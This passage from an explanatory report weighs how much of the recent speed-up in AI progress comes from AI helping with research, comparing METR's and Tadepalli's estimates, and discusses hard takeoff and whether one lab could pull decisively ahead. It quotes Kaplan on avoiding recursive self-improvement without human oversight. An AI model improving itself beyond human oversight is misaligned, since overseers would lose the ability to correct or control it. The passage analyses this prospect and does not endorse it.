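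Others question how much of the acceleration is due to AI. Under Tadepalli's formula, AI that doubled research labour would speed up progress by only 46 per cent. If the company also doubled its research computing to keep the extra labour busy, the pace of progress would double. After allowing for added computing, Tadepalli estimates AI's share of the acceleration at less than half, compared with METR's estimate of 80 per cent.

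The blogger nostalgebraist offered a different explanation. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when AI was not yet much help with research. The likely cause was large-scale reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Anthropic's models made a similar jump in late 2025, and the company may have adopted the same technique later.

Even if METR is right about the cause, one doubling does not show whether progress will keep accelerating, because improvements may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, treats it as a real prospect that the companies have to prevent for now. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote, "We must avoid recursive self-improvement without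 human oversight". METR's measurements do not show a hard takeoff in the Institute's sense, because people still do a significant part of the work.

Hanson also questioned whether one project would get far ahead of all the others, and so far the evidence favours him. By nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI's jump in 2024 put it in front for a while, and then Anthropic caught up with a jump of its own. A lead of about a year did not become permanent when AI was improving twice as fast as before. But if AI took over the research and improved a hundred times as fast, a rival a year behind would have less than four days to catch up before the leader made another year's progress.
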